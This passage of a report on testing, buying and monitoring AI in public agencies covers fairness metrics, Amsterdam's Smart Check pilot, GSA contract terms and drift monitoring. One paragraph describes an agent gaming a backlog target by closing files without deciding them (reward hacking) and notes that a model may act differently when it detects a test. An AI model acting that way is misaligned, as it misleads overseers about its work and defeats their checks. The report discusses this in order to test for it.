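Both formulas assume that testers drew the cases at random from those the system will face, that each result is independent of the others, and that the person marking the answers makes no mistakes. Results are often not independent. Ten questions about each of 20 claimants' files are less informative than one question about each of 200 claimants' files, because a badly scanned file can spoil all ten answers. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small tests even the usual correction for such clusters gave intervals that were too narrow. Neither formula allows for changes after launch.

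### Fairness measures and why they conflict

An agency can compare a model's results for different groups in several ways. Suppose the model scores 1,000 claims from each of two groups, and 100 claims in Group A and 200 in Group B are overpaid. The base rates of overpayment are then 10% and 20%.

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | All flagged ÷ everyone | 12.5% | 20% |
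| Sensitivity | Overpaid and flagged ÷ all overpaid | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | Correct but flagged ÷ all correct | 5% | 5% |
| False discovery rate | Correct but flagged ÷ all flagged | 36% | 20% |
| False positive share | Correct but flagged ÷ everyone | 4.5% | 4% |

The model seems fair to people with correct claims, who have the same 5% chance of being wrongly flagged in either group. But it flags many more claims per 1,000 in Group B, so it fails statistical parity, which requires equal flag rates. Flags are also less reliable in Group A, where 36% are wrong. To make flags equally unreliable in Group B without changing the sensitivity, the agency would have to wrongly flag 90 people instead of 40, raising the group's false positive rate from 5% to 11.25%.

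The conflict follows from the definitions. With base rate b, sensitivity s and false positive rate f:

false discovery rate = f(1 − b) ÷ [f(1 − b) + sb]

If a model flags the same share of overpayments and the same share of correct payments in two groups, but overpayments are more common in one group, its false discovery rate (the share of flagged payments that were correct) must differ between them. The only exceptions are a model that makes no false positives and one that finds no overpayments. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps between the groups at once, but an imperfect one cannot close them all.

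Officials therefore have to choose a measure according to the harm they most want to avoid. If they are most concerned about the distress of a wrongful investigation, the false positive rate is a natural choice because it measures an innocent person's risk of being investigated. If caseworkers treat a flag as evidence, the false discovery rate deserves more weight. The Digital Transformation Agency tells officials to consult affected people, record and justify their chosen definition of fairness, and ensure it complies with discrimination law. The agency also distinguishes group fairness from individual fairness, which means treating similar people alike. A model could have equal error rates for every group and still give different scores to two people in the same circumstances.

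The base rates may be wrong. If staff have investigated one group more often or judged it more harshly, the records will show more overpayments in that group even if its members make no more mistakes than others.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested for many of these problems in Smart Check, a machine-learning model that it began designing in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation, which caseworkers had been doing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and that they found no wrongdoing in more than half of their investigations of applications. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications, find errors in a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It projected savings of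 €2.4 million a year.

The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, and its developers chose a type of algorithm whose workings people could inspect. According to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would make the decision.

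The city's data protection officer and Deloitte were among those who approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables, including age, in response to the council's concerns, but continued the experiment.

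The city first tried the model without consequences for anyone. The model scored applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated those it flagged. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists that later analysed the model and its results, says the city compared groups by false positive share. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

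The journalists' figures for the first model show how much depends on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by three of the measures, but its flags were more likely to be wrong for Dutch applicants. The figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. These rates are based on investigators' labels, which the city admitted were subjective.

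Amsterdam chose the false positive share to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. But with base rates this far apart, equal shares would give applicants who had done nothing wrong unequal chances of being flagged. If the share were 15% in both groups, such an applicant would have a 28% chance of being flagged if Dutch and a 37% chance if not.

To correct the bias, the developers reweighted the training data. They gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western applicants among applications labelled as worth investigating, and did the reverse among the others. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion that the model had learned through other facts. In the next tests, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal, and the city measured a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. But the gap in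 false discovery rates had grown, and so had a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still be unfair to migrant women.

The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in a 2023 pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations, which were hardly more likely to find a problem. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, instead reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

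Lighthouse Reports gives a more specific account of the performance, but its journalists relied on totals that the city calculated for them, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. They also say the city had no current baseline because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. They suggest that the extra investigations likely arose because more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the population. For example, a model might flag 70% of the applications that need investigation and 30% of the others. If half of all applications need investigation, 70% of its flags are correct, but if only 7% need it, about 15% of its flags are correct. Raising the score needed for a flag could have reduced the number of investigations, but it would not necessarily have removed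 the bias.

The city may be right to call the bias results "inconclusive". Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a 22% relative difference. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −1 to +5 percentage points, so chance alone could explain the gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size, the city would have needed about 3,200 people in each group, four times as many applications as it had.

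In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but accepted that the city could not definitely say it was free of discrimination. The city council agreed to end the project in April 2024. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

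The city's decision to stop was reasonable, because the model had not reduced investigations as promised and the experiment burdened the people it flagged. But the city had required certainty that the model would not discriminate, which no statistical test could provide. If it had instead set a maximum acceptable gap between groups and run a pilot large enough to measure it, the developers would have had a standard they could meet or miss. As Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out, the city also went back to relying on caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased. Their decisions should be held to the same limit.

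Amsterdam was right to test the model without letting its outputs affect anyone before using it on live applications. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends that officials set out a pilot's scope, duration, performance indicators and consent process in advance. Officials should also keep a comparison group, as the benefits agency did in its trial with randomised claims.

### What changes with generative models and agents

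Testers can compare a flagging model's answer with the right one, but a chatbot's answers are open-ended. If a claimant asks whether a housing supplement will reduce her benefit, the chatbot could word a correct reply in many ways. Some automated scores measure how closely a reply's wording matches a reference answer, but "the supplement counts as income" and "the supplement never counts as income" match closely and mean opposite things. Testers do better to check replies against a list of facts they must contain and errors they must avoid.

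People can mark replies against such a list. For large tests, agencies may use another language model as the grader, but graders make mistakes. If 100 of 1,000 replies are wrong and the grader passes 40 of those 100, the error rate appears to be 6% instead of 10%. Experts should therefore re-mark a random sample of both passed and failed replies.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 language models could answer easy questions reliably, with a model as the grader. A second model reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged only about 3% of them as possibly right. This suggests that the grader rarely marked a right answer wrong. Because the review covered only answers marked wrong, it doesn't show how often the grader accepted wrong answers.

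The test has 544 questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four similar ones, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. A stricter measure is how often a model would give four correct answers to each of the four questions in a family, and on this the same five models averaged 86%. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it got right on only some tries.

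If a public agency's system is inconsistent, two claimants in the same position can get different advice because they worded a question differently or asked on different days. The benefits agency could add a criterion for consistency. It would ask each test question in four wordings, several times each, and count the questions for which every reply is correct.

The 86% does not estimate how models would do in a benefits office, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of the models used to build the test had got wrong. People made mistakes too, with individual volunteers answering the first question of each family correctly 91% of the time. About 73% of the models' wrong answers involved misreading an image, which should worry an agency that wants a model to read scanned payslips. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 45% on the consistency measure when it reasoned at length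 and 8% when it did not, so testers have to use the same settings as the live service. The researchers published only about a fifth of the questions to limit leakage. An agency should likewise write its own test questions and keep them off the internet.

An agent, which carries out a task through a series of actions, has more chances to fail than a system that gives a single reply. If an agent must complete 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes without a mistake in about 82% of cases (0.99²⁰). This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects itself. In practice, an agent may repair a mistake or base later steps on it, depending on how good the agent is.

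Testers have to examine an agent's actions as well as its final result. An agent told to clear a backlog of claims might close files without deciding them, which would look like success if testers counted only open files. Boban calls such behaviour reward hacking and recommends simulations to look for it, along with tests of how the agent runs unattended for long periods and whether people can intervene. The simulations should closely resemble real work, because a model may behave differently if it detects a test.

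Even good simulations cannot rule out rare but serious failures at a reasonable cost. By the 3/n rule, the benefits agency would need 30,000 error-free runs to be confident that an agent wrongly stops payments in fewer than one case in 10,000, and a single failure would mean starting again with an even larger test. Denying the agent the power to stop payments would be cheaper and safer.

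## Getting evidence and contract rights from suppliers

An agency that buys an AI system is responsible for the system's effects on people, but the supplier holds the model, the training data and its own test results. The supplier may also replace the model while the agency is using it, so that the agency's pre-launch tests no longer apply to the product in use. The agency may have to check for bias without seeing the training data, as South Wales Police had to with its facial recognition software, so it needs either a way to test the product from outside or a contract that obliges the supplier to help.

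Often more than one company is involved in supplying an AI tool. *GSA's New AI Clause*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool relies on a larger company's AI model, which the seller uses under a standard click-through agreement that it cannot negotiate. The seller can promise the department the model's test results, but it cannot make the larger company hand them over.

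### What to ask for and what it can prove

An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs. It can ask for seven things, and each proves something different:

| Item | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | How a stated version of the model scored on stated tests | How it will do on the agency's own cases |
| Data provenance (where the training data came from) | Which people and years the data covers, and whether the supplier had the right to use it | Whether the labels were correct |
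| Version notices | Which model was running on a given date | Whether the new version suits the agency's task |
| Logs | What the system received, looked up and produced in one case | Why the model produced it |
| Audit access | Whether the supplier's records and practices match its promises | Anything that changed after the audit |
| Incident notices | What failures the supplier knew about, and when | Failures that it missed or did not class as incidents |
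| Exit rights (return and deletion of data, help with moving) | That the agency can leave without losing its records | Whether a replacement would be any better |

Evaluation reports need the most careful reading because the supplier chooses what goes into them. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 95%, and the supplier runs five separate tests of 200 cases each but reports only the best result. On average, that result will be about 97%, which overstates the model's accuracy even though nobody falsified anything. The agency should therefore ask for every test the supplier ran on that version, with the dates and settings.

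An agency's other contract rights depend on its exit rights, although exit rights provide almost no evidence about the system itself. A supplier has little reason to hurry with an incident report if it knows that the agency cannot move its records elsewhere.

In M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget encourages agencies to document what a purchased system can and cannot do, where its data came from and how its supplier intends people to use it. For a high-impact use, the impact assessment must summarize the data behind the system and how well that data suits the purpose. An agency will struggle to write that summary if it bought the model without any right to this information.

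### Testing without inside access

The same memorandum requires agencies to test AI even when they lack the source code, model or data. They must then use other methods, such as querying the service and observing the outputs, or giving evaluation data to the vendor and obtaining the results.

To use the first method on a chatbot, the benefits agency would send its test questions through the same screens claimants will use and record the date and model version with every reply. Testers can also check robustness without seeing inside the model. For example, something is wrong if the chatbot gives different advice to two invented claimants who differ only in country of birth.

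Testing through queries has several blind spots:

- It covers only the inputs that somebody thought to send. A model might answer thousands of questions well and fail on one unusual phrase.
- It shows a pattern but not its cause. Testers may find that the flagging model gives higher scores to people with high rents without learning that past staff errors about the housing supplement taught it to do so.
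- It cannot show whether the model saw the questions during training.
- It applies to the version that answered. A supplier could send the agency's trial queries to a different model or configuration from the one claimants will get.

When an agency runs a private test on a supplier's system, the supplier can usually see the queries, so the contract should forbid the supplier to train on them. Otherwise the test becomes less useful each time staff run it.

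The second method is necessary when a supplier won't let outsiders near a system, or when sending thousands of cases one by one would take too long. It requires more trust because the supplier can see all the cases before it reports any results, so it could tune the model to them, rerun the failures or have a person correct the answers. The Office of Management and Budget addresses part of this problem by advising agencies to ensure that vendors do not rely directly on test data to train their systems. An agency can also send the cases without the correct answers, mark the results itself and keep back some similar cases to run later under observation. If the model scores 96% on the cases the supplier handled and 88% on a few hundred the supplier never saw, the agency should rely on the 88% figure.

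Evaluation data may contain real people's records, so sending it to a supplier can be a disclosure that privacy law restricts. Invented records avoid this problem, but they tend to be tidier than real ones.

### Australian and American contract terms

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses that agencies can copy into their contracts. The clauses cover suppliers who provide an AI system and those who use AI while providing something else, such as consultants who draft a report with a chatbot. Each clause binds a supplier only if it is in that supplier's contract.

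The American government has gone further towards compulsory terms. M-25-21 recommends that agencies keep sufficient rights to their data, consider terms that prevent lock-in to one vendor, and stop vendors from using government data to improve commercial products without express permission. M-25-22, a companion memorandum on buying AI, directs agencies to include certain terms in their contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). Because the memorandum applies only to agencies, someone still had to write the contract terms that would bind suppliers.

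The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the federal government's central purchasing, has now done so for large language models. It published drafts in March and June 2026 and took two rounds of comments. The final clause took effect on 19 October with some changes industry groups requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). GSA issued it as a deviation from its existing regulations, and formal rulemaking has yet to follow. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts.

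The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It generally leaves out AI that contractors use only internally. The Australian templates therefore cover a consultant who drafts a report with a chatbot, but the American clause usually does not. The American clause would also exclude the benefits agency's flagging model if it is an ordinary statistical model, even though it could harm claimants more than a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours.

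### What the GSA clause requires

The government may run its own automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, and the supplier must make best efforts to provide the necessary tools and interfaces. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) explains that the government can run these assessments on the system as the supplier has deployed and configured it for government users, which deals with the last blind spot in the list above. The June draft allowed unannounced assessments with undisclosed benchmarks, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Secrecy makes it harder for suppliers to tune a model to the test, but it also keeps them from disputing a score if they don't know what the government measured.

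The government may suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed a performance problem. If the government ends an order because of the supplier's failure, the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the order's value. An agency that spent $800,000 removing a system bought under a $2 million order could recover at most $500,000.

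The data terms cover the documents that officials type into a chatbot and also a new category, "Government Usage Context", which Wiley (2026) describes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This category consists of records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or what it is working on. A list of search topics could qualify even if it contains no names. When the contract ends, the supplier must permanently delete government data and anything custom-made from it, including fine-tuned model weights, and document the deletion. The supplier must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.

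For AI agents, the supplier must provide a summary of the recorded steps, the sources the system retrieved and the models that handled each request, so far as the system records them. Under the clause, this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". Officials can use it to establish that an agent opened the wrong claimant's file, but not to establish why.

If a supplier identifies a material change to a model that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the outputs worse, it has seven calendar days to notify the government. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and any negative effects found. As Zava points out, the seven days run from when the supplier identifies the change, so the notice may arrive after the public has been using the worse model for weeks. A supplier whose own tests show an improvement may not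 have to send this notice, even if the new version does worse on one agency's task.

When a supplier plans to replace a model, it must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the old and new versions together, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. This is the more useful right, because the agency can send both models the same cases. Suppose the old version of a chatbot answers 950 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the new one answers 930. If testers treat these as two unrelated samples, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about −0.1 to 4.1 percentage points, so chance could explain it. But the questions were the same, so testers can look only at those on which the versions differ:

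- old version right, new version wrong: 45
- old version wrong, new version right: 25

If the versions were equally good, these two numbers should be close. A standard test (McNemar's) divides the difference by the square root of the total:

z = (45 − 25) ÷ √(45 + 25) ≈ 2.4

This is above 1.96, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The agency can also read the 45 new failures to see who would be worse off. If 30 of them concern disability claims, the agency has a reason to refuse the new version that it could not have found in the overall score.

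An agency can do little with an evaluation window if it has no test set. The benefits agency's staff review 3,000 claims a year, or about 250 in 30 days. A random sample of 250 would include only about five overpaid claims, far too few to measure the sensitivity of a new flagging model. If the agency negotiates a similar window for that model, it needs to have a set of correctly labelled claims ready before the notice arrives.

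An agency may get less notice when a company further up the supply chain controls a model's retirement. The contractor then only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor. In a current example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of its Claude Sonnet model on 30 November, 61 days later. An agency that heard through a contractor on the fifth business day would have had 54 days. OpenAI planned to close its evaluation service on 30 November too, so a team that tested models with that service also had to rebuild its tests.

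### How people received the clause

Suppliers had objected to the drafts. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that opposed the June version, partly because it might have excluded open-source AI and partly because of its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Those principles come from a 2025 executive order on what it calls "woke AI". GSA removed most references to them and instead asks suppliers for reasonable efforts to make models accurate, objective and open about uncertainty.

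Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the removal with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). She had also proposed a test much like the new definition of usage context. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the clause a significant improvement but thought an official could still use the wording on objectivity to put political pressure on a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepted that the government should test for bias but objected to the accompanying phrase "unsolicited ideological content" because nobody can say what it means. Without a definition, an agency also cannot set a pass mark for such content, so a supplier cannot show that it has met one. The Alliance for Digital Innovation,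 an industry group, saw many improvements but said several parts could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

The weakest part of the clause may be its qualifiers. It requires only "reasonable efforts" on access to a successor model, and "best efforts" on testing tools and vetting subcontractors. A small seller with no power over its AI provider probably could not sign anything stricter, but an agency can't treat such a promise as evidence. As Zava recommends, the agency should test each right during a pilot, for example by running a benchmark and retrieving a log.

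### Who decides which uses are allowed

Many AI companies forbid certain uses of their models, including some that are lawful. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have licensed the government to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. The June draft pulled back from the licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause, developed from the June draft, still overrides any supplier policy or terms of service that conflict with it.

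The US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, took the dispute furthest. In July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but still banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February.

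On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Any team that had built a system on Claude had at most six months to choose, test and install a replacement, for reasons unrelated to how well its system worked.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found that one was "unlawful retaliation" and concluded that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other by two votes to one, with the majority holding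 that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk covered by a 2018 procurement security law. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the ruling supports restrictions on the military's own use of Claude and on defence contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

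The government argues that legislators and courts should set the limits on surveillance and the use of force, because voters can remove legislators, while a company's executives answer to its owners. If every supplier adds its own bans, what officials may do depends on which product they bought. Someone also has to interpret terms such as "mass surveillance", and a military commander has good reason not to want a contractor doing that during an operation.

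Suppliers can answer that the law may lag behind the technology. Legislators wrote many surveillance rules when a person had to read each file, which limited how many people a government could watch. A model that can read every file removes that limit, even if the law stays the same. The government can reply that Congress should fix this, though people may be harmed in the meantime.

Suppliers also know things about their models that buyers do not, including which tasks the models do unreliably. For assurance, this is the better argument for a ban, but it holds only while the evidence shows that the model is unreliable. If careful tests showed that a model had become reliable at a task, a supplier that still refused to allow it would need a moral or commercial reason. Suppliers also have gaps in their knowledge, since they may never see the classified settings in which the military uses their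 products.

A company may normally refuse to sell for a purpose it dislikes, and the buyer may buy from someone else. The supply chain designation went further by also restricting what other contractors could use. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals court widened the range of conduct that can count as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position. If suppliers fear that stating a restriction could lead to such a designation, they may become less willing to put their models' limits in writing, and agencies need those limits to decide what to test.

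### What a "lawful use" term leaves unproved

A lawful-use term determines whether the supplier can object to a use, but it does not establish that the use is lawful or worthwhile, or that the model can do the job. Agency officials usually judge lawfulness first, and they can get it wrong, as with Robodebt.

The right may also be hard to exercise. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause*, a law firm's analysis of the March draft, notes that developers build some safeguards into a model during training, which makes them difficult to separate or switch off for one customer. An agency could therefore have a contractual right to an answer that the model still refuses to give. If the supplier retrains the model to comply, its behaviour may also change in other ways, so the agency needs to repeat its tests.

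Contracts could let the agency decide which lawful uses to pursue, but require the supplier to disclose any uses for which it has found the model unreliable or has not tested it. If a supplier warns that its software often misidentifies faces in poor light, a contract term permitting any lawful use would still let the police use it at night. The impact assessment should then include the warning, the police's own night-time test results and the name of the official who accepted the risk.

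## Monitoring a system in operation

Test results and supplier promises describe a system at one moment. After launch, the cases, the software, the staff's habits and the law can all change, so an agency has to keep checking that its original evidence still holds. Monitoring is a loop with five steps:

1. record a baseline at launch;
2. log what the system receives and produces, which version produced it and what staff did next;
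3. compare the results with thresholds;
4. investigate anything outside them;
5. fix the system, restrict its use or switch it off.

### From baseline to alarm

Live cases may differ from test cases, so the agency also needs to measure how the system performs in its first weeks of service. *Beyond the Questionnaire* (2026), a concept paper based on doctoral research at the University of Portsmouth, treats this as a separate phase of assurance. Its example is a system that sends incoming letters to the right staff. At launch, the department would record what kinds of letters arrive, how accurately the system routes them, how long they take to reach someone and whether routing differs between demographic groups. It would then set a normal range for each measure before the project team handed the system to the team that runs the service.

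The paper compares four frameworks that British departments often use and concludes that three of them contain little about monitoring systems in operation. Only one person classified the frameworks, and nobody has tested whether its proposal improves results. Still, a department cannot tell whether letters took longer in June than in March if it never recorded the March times.

A baseline measured at launch can make an early fault look normal. If the benefits agency expects its model to flag 6.5% of claims and the model flags 12% in the first month, staff should find out why before they accept 12% as the baseline. The first month may also be unusual, for example because seasonal workers claim in winter.

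For each claim, the log should contain the data the model received, its score, the model version, the caseworker's decision and any later correction. Staff need the original data because records change. If someone corrects a claimant's income in May, the agency can't reproduce the March score without the old figure. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) requires testers to check that a system records errors and relevant changes, including who made each change, when, and in which version. These logs contain personal information, so the agency must also limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

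Under the same standard, agencies "must" monitor performance and drift against metrics chosen in advance, but only "should" set alert thresholds and decide who receives each alert. An agency could therefore comply without anyone having to act on the results. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a similar case in Canada. A provincial ministry tracked staff use of Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only generative AI website it had approved, but set no target and did not analyse the low figures. Between April and August 2025, other popular generative AI sites accounted for 94% of staff use.

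Thresholds can also be too sensitive. Suppose an agency tracks 20 independent measures and sets each alarm so that chance alone triggers it in 5% of months. It will get at least one false alarm in about 64% of months (1 − 0.95²⁰), and staff will soon start ignoring the alarms. If it sets each alarm at three standard deviations from the normal value, the share of months with a false alarm falls to about 5%.

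### Five kinds of change

A system's performance can degrade when its inputs change over time, which the Digital Transformation Agency calls data drift, or when the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, which it calls concept drift. A system can also go wrong without drift if someone changes the model, staff use the system differently or the law changes.

| What changes | Example at the benefits agency | How staff could notice |
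|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Rents rise, and the model gives higher scores to people with high rents | Compare each input with its range at launch |
| Relation between inputs and correct answers | Employers start reporting wages automatically, so a missing payslip no longer suggests an overpayment | Compare flags with the results of reviews |
| The model | The supplier installs a new version | Score the same test claims every week |
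| How staff use it | Busy caseworkers agree with flags without opening the file | Track how often they disagree and how long they take |
| The law | Parliament exempts another payment from income | Recheck the affected rows of the traceability table |

The right response depends on the cause. Retraining the model on recent claims may help with the first two changes, but it won't make caseworkers open files. After a change in the law, a model retrained on old cases would still apply the old law. Australia's rule-based welfare software stayed the same while the law changed, and monitoring the data would not have revealed that fault.

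The Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to understand how automatic updates and continued learning during use could affect a live system, and whether they can disable either. To find out how staff work with a system, it suggests watching them use it or interviewing them in person. These methods may reveal more than a cheaper survey, since a caseworker who approves every flag may honestly report that she reviews them all.

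### What the stability index misses

A common measure of data drift is the population stability index, which analysts have long used in credit scoring. Staff divide cases into groups, such as bands of scores, and compare each group's share of the total now with its share at launch:

index = sum of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A group adds nothing to the index if its share is unchanged, and a positive amount if it has risen or fallen. By convention, analysts treat a value below 0.1 as stable.

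Suppose rising rents push the share of claims that the benefits agency's model flags from 6.5% to 9%:

- flagged: (0.09 − 0.065) × ln(0.09 ÷ 0.065) ≈ 0.0081
- not flagged: (0.91 − 0.935) × ln(0.91 ÷ 0.935) ≈ 0.0007
- index ≈ 0.009

This is less than a tenth of the usual alarm level, yet staff now investigate 2,500 more people a year. If all the extra flags are on correct claims, the reviews cost another $250,000. At the rates in the benefit calculation, staff also wrongly suspend payments to 250 more people, who lose another $250,000 in total. Together, these losses turn the model's yearly gain of $20,000 into a loss of $480,000. The index would not reach 0.1 until the flagged share rose to about 16%.

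The index can also trigger an alarm when a change is harmless. If the share of people who claim online rises from 50% to 80%, the index is about 0.42, even if the model works equally well on paper and online claims.

A simple monthly count would have revealed the rise in flags. The agency receives about 8,333 claims a month and expects to flag 542, with a standard deviation of about 22. At a 9% flag rate, it flags 750, which is far outside the normal range.

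But neither the count nor the index shows whether the extra flags are correct. They may be, if overpayments have become more common. The agency therefore also needs outcome measures, such as the share of reviewed claims that were overpaid and the numbers of wrongful suspensions and successful appeals. It should calculate these separately for different groups of claimants, because a stable average can hide a worse result for one group.

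### Errors that the records leave out

To measure outcomes, staff need to know the correct answer for each case, called the ground truth. An agency that checks only the claims its model flags learns which flags were wrong but not which overpayments the model missed.

Suppose more claimants begin to earn money through delivery apps, a kind of work that was rare when the agency trained its model. Overpayments rise, but the model catches no more than before:

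| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and overpaid | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Flagged but correct | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Overpaid but not flagged | 400 | 1,400 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 53% |

The agency's records contain only the first two rows, so the two years look identical.

The agency can fill this gap by checking a random sample of the 93,500 claims that the model did not flag. If staff check 2,000 of them in the second year, they should find about 30 overpayments, or 1.5%. Applying that rate to all the unflagged claims gives an estimate of about 1,400 missed overpayments:

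sensitivity ≈ 1,600 ÷ (1,600 + 1,400) ≈ 53%

The Wilson interval for the sample's true sensitivity is about 45% to 62%, well below the required 80%. In the first year, staff would find about nine overpayments and the interval would be 67% to 88%. A sample of this size can therefore reveal a large fall in sensitivity, but not a fall from 80% to 76%.

At $100 each, 2,000 checks cost $200,000, ten times the model's yearly gain. A sample of 500 would cost $50,000 and should contain about two overpayments in the first year and seven or eight in the second, which may be enough for a warning. Even the smaller sample would turn the model's gain into a loss, so the agency should include the cost of monitoring when it decides whether to buy a system.

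Reviewers should not know whether the model flagged a claim, because knowing could influence their judgement. The agency should also keep paying people while it checks their randomly selected claims. The results of these random checks are also useful for retraining the model. If the agency retrains only on claims that the old model flagged, the training data will include few of the app workers' overpayments, and the new model will probably miss them too.

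Sometimes staff learn the correct answer only long after the model has flagged a claim. If an investigation takes four months, most overpayments flagged in May will still be unconfirmed in June, and the model will seem to have got worse. Staff should compare flags of the same age, for example by counting how many from January and how many from May they had confirmed after 30 days.

People who give up on a service can also be missing from its records. The Canada Revenue Agency reported that 77% of callers were satisfied with its telephone service. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) found that this figure came from surveys of less than 2% of answered calls and left out everyone who had not reached staff. The Digital Transformation Agency advises agencies to look for such gaps by checking whether some demographic groups are not using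 a system at all.

### The Canadian tax chatbot

The same auditors tested Charlie, the tax agency's chatbot, which answered common questions about taxes and benefits. Charlie was rule-based and did not generate new text, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). The auditors asked it six questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie answered two correctly, while other publicly available AI tools answered five correctly.

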